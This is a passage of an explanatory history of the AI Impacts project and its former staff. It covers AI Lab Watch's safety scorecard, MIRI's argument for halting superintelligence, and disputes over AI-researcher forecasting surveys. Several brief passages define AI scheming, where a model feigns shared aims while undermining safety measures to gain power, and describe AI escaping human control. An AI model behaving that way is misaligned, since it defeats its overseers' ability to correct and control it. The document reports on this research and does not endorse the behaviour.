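Korzekwa was still on the staff in October 2023. The 2025 paper lists AI Impacts as his affiliation, but this only shows where he did the work. An undated Foresight Institute biography, *Rick Korzewka* (the institute's spelling), describes him as a physicist who had spent several years at a nonprofit and was looking for research or policy work on pressing problems in global or national security.

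Korzekwa joined FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit co-founded by Adam Gleave, one of the optimists Asya Bergal had interviewed in 2019. According to FAR.AI's staff page, *Rick Korzekwa*, he is a project manager who mainly supports its "deception pod" and also helps with recruiting and grantmaking. It is unconfirmed when he left AI Impacts and when he joined FAR.AI.

### Zach Stein-Perlman and AI Lab Watch

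Stein-Perlman helped with the 2022 survey of researchers and reviewed existing surveys of American public opinion on AI. In 2023 he wrote more and more about AI companies, including their safety policies and statements on regulation.

On 30 April 2024 Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch, a website that scored the leading AI companies on safety. In his launch post, *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, he described the project as unfunded, unaffiliated and "just me". He was already spending most of his time on it, so he had probably left AI Impacts by then.

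To produce the scores, Stein-Perlman listed actions that companies could take to make powerful AI safer, and then used public information to check which company had taken which. He grouped the actions into categories and gave each action and each category a weight. The weights reflected how important something was for safety and how much it revealed about a company. In outline, a company's overall score was a weighted average of its category scores:

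overall score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here s is the score in a category and w is its weight, with the weights adding up to one.

The company with the best record on safety research is a useful example. In the second version of the scorecard, from 2025, it received these scores:

| Category | Score |
|---|---|
| Doing, publishing and supporting safety research | 70% |
| Testing models for dangerous capabilities | 44% |
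| Preparing to prevent catastrophic misuse | 14% |
| Preparing for models that scheme | 4% |
| Preparing to protect model weights and code | 3% |

A model schemes if it pretends to share its developers' aims while undermining their safety measures to gain power. If the five categories had equal weights, the company would average 27%. If the last two counted double, it would average about 20%. The overall score depends heavily on the weights, which Stein-Perlman called "largely judgment calls". The weights don't affect the scores within each category, however, and no company got more than 8% for scheming or 5% for security.

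Stein-Perlman (2025) announced the second version of the scorecard in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, where he said he didn't feel great about the numbers and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. Several readers disliked the numbers. Zac Hatfield-Dodds asked why, in that case, there were so many of them, and another reader asked what a score of 100% or 37% would mean. Stein-Perlman answered that the numbers conveyed a lot of real information and were much better than any existing substitute.

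A more serious problem is that the scores depended on public evidence, so to some extent the scorecard measured how much companies disclosed as well as how safe they were. When the site launched, one reader pointed out that Google probably had better information security than OpenAI or Anthropic, because it had far more experience protecting valuable data. Stein-Perlman agreed, but said he couldn't find objective criteria that would capture this from the outside. Critics of the first version also complained that it penalized companies for releasing model weights, whether or not the release was dangerous, and Stein-Perlman accepted that this was a flaw.

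Stein-Perlman had a stronger case when readers wanted him to give companies credit for promises. One argued that OpenAI deserved points for its "huge" commitment to devote 20% of its computing power to the team working on controlling superintelligence. He replied that OpenAI had promised 20% of what it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. Since companies' use of computing power was growing exponentially, this might be very little by 2027.

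He had originally planned to pressure the companies by attracting public attention. Weeks before the launch he realized this wouldn't work, and he published the site largely to get feedback on what to do with it. The articles he wrote alongside the scorecard are probably more useful than the scores, because they contain specific criticisms readers can check.

One of Stein-Perlman's most important posts on AI Lab Watch was *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, from June 2025. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were testing their models for dangerous abilities and publishing reports that concluded the models were safe enough. Stein-Perlman found that the models often did well on these tests, especially on biological weapons and hacking, and that the companies usually didn't explain why such strong results indicated safety. He also thought the companies were failing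 to draw out the models' full abilities, so the models could do more than the tests showed.

In a post that Reletter's *AI Lab Watch* summarizes, Stein-Perlman wrote that companies can show either that a model lacks dangerous capabilities or that it is safe even if it has them. Companies had relied on the first argument until about May 2025, but by August they had started to rely on the second, which made the quality of their safeguards much more important. The best score for preventing misuse on Stein-Perlman's scorecard was 14%.

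His last major review, *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025), concluded that all the leading American AI companies opposed strong regulation to some degree. Anthropic had the best record. It supported SB 53, a light California safety law that OpenAI opposed. It also opposed letting the federal government override state AI laws, while OpenAI, Google and Meta supported the override. But Anthropic, too, basically opposed any regulation that went beyond transparency. Stein-Perlman's own impression was that SB 53 and a similar New York bill, the RAISE Act, were too weak to matter. He still concluded that they would be "substantially good" because experts he trusted thought so, though he admitted he didn't really understand their reasons.

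Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining AI Lab Watch in September 2025, though he left open the possibility of returning to it or handing it to someone else. Its newsletter stopped at about the same time, after 20 issues. He moved on to researching where donors should give, and in late 2025 he published posts on how political donations might affect a donor's career and on the tax treatment of year-end gifts. In September 2026, he described his work as "prioritization research for longtermist philanthropy", meaning philanthropy that aims to improve the long-run future. This is similar to the work AI Impacts grew out of, which was an attempt to rank philanthropic causes.

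### Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson

Heninger is also a plasma physicist, with a background in turbulence and chaos theory, and he worked on fusion power before turning to AI. His first finished piece for AI Impacts added human altitude records to the study of technological jumps.

In December 2022, he and Johnson were collecting cases in which people had decided not to pursue a technology despite apparent incentives. Grace had just argued that people concerned about AI should consider slowing it down more seriously. Cases of restraint would weaken the common reply that nobody can hold back a technology that promises so much money and power, but only if the incentives were real. For example, nobody has pursued human cloning on any scale, but that is little evidence about AI if hardly anyone stood to gain much from cloning.

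They also asked where even a very powerful AI should be unable to do much better than people. They started from computational irreducibility, the idea that some processes can be predicted only by working through every step. Chaotic systems such as the weather set a related limit, because small measurement errors keep growing. If the errors double every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely adds only about ten days of forecast, because 2¹⁰ is roughly 1,000. Greater intelligence would be of limited help in predicting such a system, but it might help a great deal in changing it, so these limits don't show that powerful AI would be safe.

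Johnson also reviewed research on the cognitive abilities of honeybees, began a similar review for ants, and looked for evidence on how uniform the brain's cortex is. These projects bear on the same question as Tegan McCaslin's earlier comparison of primates and birds.

Heninger was still at AI Impacts in October 2023. He is now a senior research manager at MATS, the training program for AI safety researchers, but the date of his move is unconfirmed. According to the MATS page *Jeffrey Heninger*, his policy research looks at how other technologies developed and how society reacted to them, in order to understand and shape AI policy.

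### Harlan Stewart and MIRI's case for stopping

In late 2022, Stewart was working on his first historical project, a study of Alexander Fleming's efforts to warn people that misusing penicillin could breed resistant bacteria. Fleming had discovered the drug in 1928. In his 1945 Nobel lecture, he imagined a man who treats a sore throat with too little penicillin, breeds resistant bacteria and infects his wife, who then dies because the drug no longer works. Similarly, some of the people who made AI possible are now warning about it. The main difference is that resistance builds up over many years, with chances to respond along the way, while an AI that escaped human control might leave no chance to respond.

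Stewart went on to work at MIRI, which takes a much firmer position than AI Impacts does. The fullest account of that position is MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), which MIRI updated in December 2025. The argument has five steps:

1. AI progress will not stop at human level.
2. Superintelligent AI is very likely to pursue goals.
3. Those goals are very likely to be the wrong ones.
4. Building a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous.
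5. A sufficiently aggressive policy response can still prevent this.

MIRI would be "uncomfortable ruling out" AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. MIRI expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods.

Much of the evidence for the first step comes from games and hardware. Within a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. In three days, AlphaGo Zero learned to beat every human player without seeing any human games. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Engineers can often give an AI ten times more computing power by connecting ten times as many chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limited the growth of the human brain.

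This is good evidence that human ability is not a natural stopping point. It is weaker evidence about how quickly AI would overtake people at everything else, since a Go program can play itself millions of times and every game has a clear winner. The first step is also the easiest to accept. Someone could agree with all of it and still think developers will manage to give AI acceptable goals, so the argument for extinction depends much more on the third step.

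MIRI is far more pessimistic than the researchers Stewart helped to survey, partly because they were answering different questions. MIRI's prediction assumes people build superintelligence with roughly today's methods, while a respondent who expected HLMI in 2047 could assume that safety research would improve a lot by then. But this probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the respondents' median of about 5% and an outcome that MIRI expects by default.

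## The project since 2024: Weinstein-Raun, Grace and the fourth survey

The four people who worked full-time at AI Impacts in October 2023 had all left by November 2026. At that time, it listed Katja Grace as its only researcher, with Caitlin Elizondo and Jimmy Rintjema in support roles.

The old staff stopped writing for the project's blog in the summer of 2024. Heninger wrote five posts between May and July of that year, three of them about how environmentalism became partisan between 1980 and 2008. He concluded that partisanship had made the movement neither more popular nor more effective, and advised other movements to avoid it. The next five posts, the last of them in October 2025, were all by Grace or people outside the staff.

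The reasons for the four departures are not public. A shortage of money is an obvious possibility, since in December 2022 the project had only enough for five to eight months. But in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), Grace wrote that it had been easy to find funding for "this kind of work", meaning the surveys. Funding may have been harder to find for the historical research most of the staff were doing.

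### Ben Weinstein-Raun

Ben Weinstein-Raun, who had helped run the 2022 and 2023 surveys as an outside collaborator, became acting director of AI Impacts around 2025 while holding another job. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI hacking and whether people can control the most advanced models, lists him as a senior researcher. He is a software engineer who has also worked at MIRI, the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, the self-driving car company Cruise and SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA. He holds several patents related to autonomous vehicles.

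Palisade still called him acting director of AI Impacts in February 2026, though staff biographies often go out of date. By November 2026 the AI Impacts home page listed Grace as the project's leader. The date his directorship ended is unconfirmed. AI Impacts does not name him among its past contributors, but that list is incomplete and also leaves out Elizabeth Santos, the operations lead in 2022.

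In September 2024, TIME (2024) described Grace as leading a research team, and she now appears to be the whole of it.

### Work with outside help

With so few staff, the project relied on collaborators. In April 2024 it announced an essay competition on the "automation of wisdom and philosophy", with $25,000 in prizes, and the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt announced the winners that October. In August, Grace and Nathan Young published *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, with polls on which arguments readers found most compelling. They also showed about 500 people an argument for AI risk to see how they would react, in what Grace called a "casual little survey".

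The most important outside contribution was Tom Adamczewski's new analysis of the 2023 survey, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024). Adamczewski started from the individual answers and made four changes to how a headline date is calculated from them.

Among respondents asked to name a year, the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years away for HLMI and 70 years away for full automation of labor (FAOL). The strange gap between the two milestones therefore comes from the individual answers, not from the curve-fitting. The mean answer for FAOL was about 784,000 years because a few people gave enormous numbers, so averaging the years directly is not useful.

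Adamczewski's first change was to combine HLMI and FAOL in a single forecast. He found that others had reported the HLMI date far more widely than the FAOL date, which made the survey's respondents look more bullish than they were.

His second change was to take the median of the respondents' curves instead of the mean. Suppose three people put the chance of a milestone by a certain year at 1%, 5% and 90%. The mean is 32%, but the median is 5%. In the early years, when most people give low probabilities and a few give high ones, the median is lower than the mean. Much later, most people are nearly certain and a few doubters pull the mean down, so the median is higher.

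He also replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones. A gamma curve has two adjustable parameters, so it usually can't pass through all three of a respondent's answers. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The more flexible curves changed the overall forecast very little.

| Forecast | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
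| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The published paper has 2116 instead of 2110 for FAOL.)

The combined forecast reaches 80% before either of the original ones. Averaging two forecasts could not do that, so the median must be responsible. Yet Adamczewski had "very low" confidence that the median was an improvement. He had considered another method, the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to extreme answers. It would combine forecasts of 0.1% and 10% into about 1%, whereas the ordinary mean gives about 5%. But the method failed because so many of the fitted curves were practically at zero or one.

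He was moderately confident about combining the two milestones. The objection is that respondents' answers about them contradict each other. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *AI Impacts Survey* that HLMI covers every task, not just intellectual ones, which is a very high bar, yet respondents place it decades before FAOL. Combining the two sets of answers gives a date in the middle, but no reason to believe one set over the other.

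Adamczewski was most confident about his fourth change, which was to show how much the respondents disagreed. The middle half put the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. He recommended that people stop quoting a single year and instead say that automation is unlikely (20%) by 2048 and likely (80%) by 2103. This seems more useful than his new median date. The headline date moved from 2047 to 2073 without any new answers, which is a good reason not to rely on either year. AI Impacts planned to use his code for later surveys.

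### The 2024 survey

Grace led the fourth survey in 2024. It had 1,580 respondents, 43% fewer than the year before. The response rate probably fell too. Grace mentions tens of thousands of people who did not take part. If that means at least 20,000, the response rate was at most about 7%.

The results of the 2024 survey were also slow to appear. The team ran the 2023 survey in October and published the findings the following January. The 2024 results were still "coming soon" at the end of October 2025 and came out in 2026. The loss of staff is a likely reason. The delay matters because, as Grace wrote in defense of publishing before peer review, survey results about AI are much more interesting sooner than later.

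AI Impacts summarizes the researchers' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". "Sooner" suggests that the forecasts moved earlier again, though the summary gives no figure for the change.

Some forecasts from the previous round already look slow. In January 2024, Grace and colleagues reported that the 2023 respondents, taken together, gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment processing site from scratch, download and fine-tune a large language model by itself, and create a song indistinguishable from a new one by a popular musician. Coding agents can now do the first two. The song is harder to judge because the answer depends on the listener. It is not very surprising for an event to happen two years before its 50% date, so these cases alone are weak evidence of how good the forecasts were.

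Todd (2026) made a broader and more informative comparison in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scoring several groups' forecasts against 18 months of progress. AI experts did better than superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events), but both groups underestimated progress. Only the heads of AI companies mostly overestimated it, and only slightly.

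In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where credit cards are a 7 and the rise of humans is a 10. Both experts and superforecasters expected more impact in spring 2026 than they had nine months before. The people who answered AI Impacts' survey in 2024 would probably give earlier dates today.

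In AI Impacts' surveys, the forecast wait for HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023, a drop of 21 years in seven. This doesn't fit the common complaint that forecasts always put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they are made. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the evidence for that pattern comes from a limited dataset.

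### The dispute over method

The 2023 results led to headlines about a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, and then a backlash, including Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Other critics replied to Grace in the comments on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, her January 2024 summary. She answered the main objections in the FAQ in October 2025.

Many critics first objected to the 15% response rate. Grace replied that this rate is normal. An analysis of 199 surveys had found a median of 26%, but only about 10% would be expected for an invitation list of more than 20,000 people. A similar survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues in 2025 got 4%. This shows that AI Impacts recruited competently, but not that the respondents were representative, since a normal response rate can still produce a biased sample.

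One commenter had proposed inviting a random sample of about 4,000 researchers and paying each respondent $100. The commenter estimated that paying the 2023 respondents cost about $138,000. The same money would pay 1,380 people $100 each, a response rate of 35%. But some questions go to only 5% of respondents, so about 70 people would answer each of those instead of about 140. For the questions about extinction, which nearly everyone gets in some form, the smaller sample would probably be better. Grace accepts part of this idea and suggests paying some people much more than $50 to find out whether their answers differ.

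Self-selection is the more serious worry, because people who fear AI might be more willing to answer. Grace first replies that most people did not know what the survey would ask. The 2023 invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress". People could look at three pages before they had to answer anything, and only the third mentioned extinction. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few people can have quit over the questions about extinction.

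Her best evidence comes from respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Their median for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power was also 5%, so enthusiasts for AI safety can't be the cause of the headline figure. But this argument relies on the people who know least about the subject. Their answers help show that the sample isn't full of activists, but they are poor evidence about the risk.

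The test also can't detect people who stayed away because they dislike the topic. In 2024 the team gave non-respondents a link to explain why they hadn't taken part, and twelve did. Two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research, including campaigns to slow AI down. Twelve people are too few to show how common this is. Selection could also bias the results the other way if researchers who are excited about AI's potential are more likely to reply. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were less likely than average to take part, and those who did expected HLMI earlier and estimated higher risks.

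Grace concedes most of the criticism about wording. She lists inconsistent and unreliable predictions first among the survey's weaknesses, and says the team uses several wordings so that readers can see the problem. She admits that nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction, because the questions include other permanent disasters, and some respondents wrote that they had these in mind.

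A related objection is that people who say 5% may mean something much smaller. Karger and colleagues found in 2023 that one group gave extinction probabilities almost a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and answering in the form "1 in X". Grace finds it hard to believe that someone who means 0.0001% would write 5% instead of 0% or 1%. She adds that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher numbers. These replies are reasonable, but an experiment would be better evidence. The survey already assigns wordings at random, so AI Impacts could give some respondents the "1 in X" version and compare the answers.

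Grace argues that the team has little reason to please funders, because money for the surveys is easy to find and much of it is spent on payments meant to reduce bias. This is her weakest reply, because in December 2022 the project was short of money and still looking for someone to cover the $30,000 it had paid to that year's respondents. The better defense is that the questions have barely changed since 2016, and that Adamczewski's code and the 2023 data are public, so a suspicious reader can redo the analysis.

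Some critics think the exercise is pointless because AI researchers have no sound technical basis for predicting the future. Grace agrees that the forecasts are rough, but replies that policymakers have to act on guesses about AI anyway, and that the survey disproves the old claim that nobody who works on AI is worried about extinction. In 2023, at least 38% of respondents, roughly a thousand people, gave a 10% or greater chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Even if every researcher who didn't reply would have answered zero, this group would still be about 6% of everyone the team reached.
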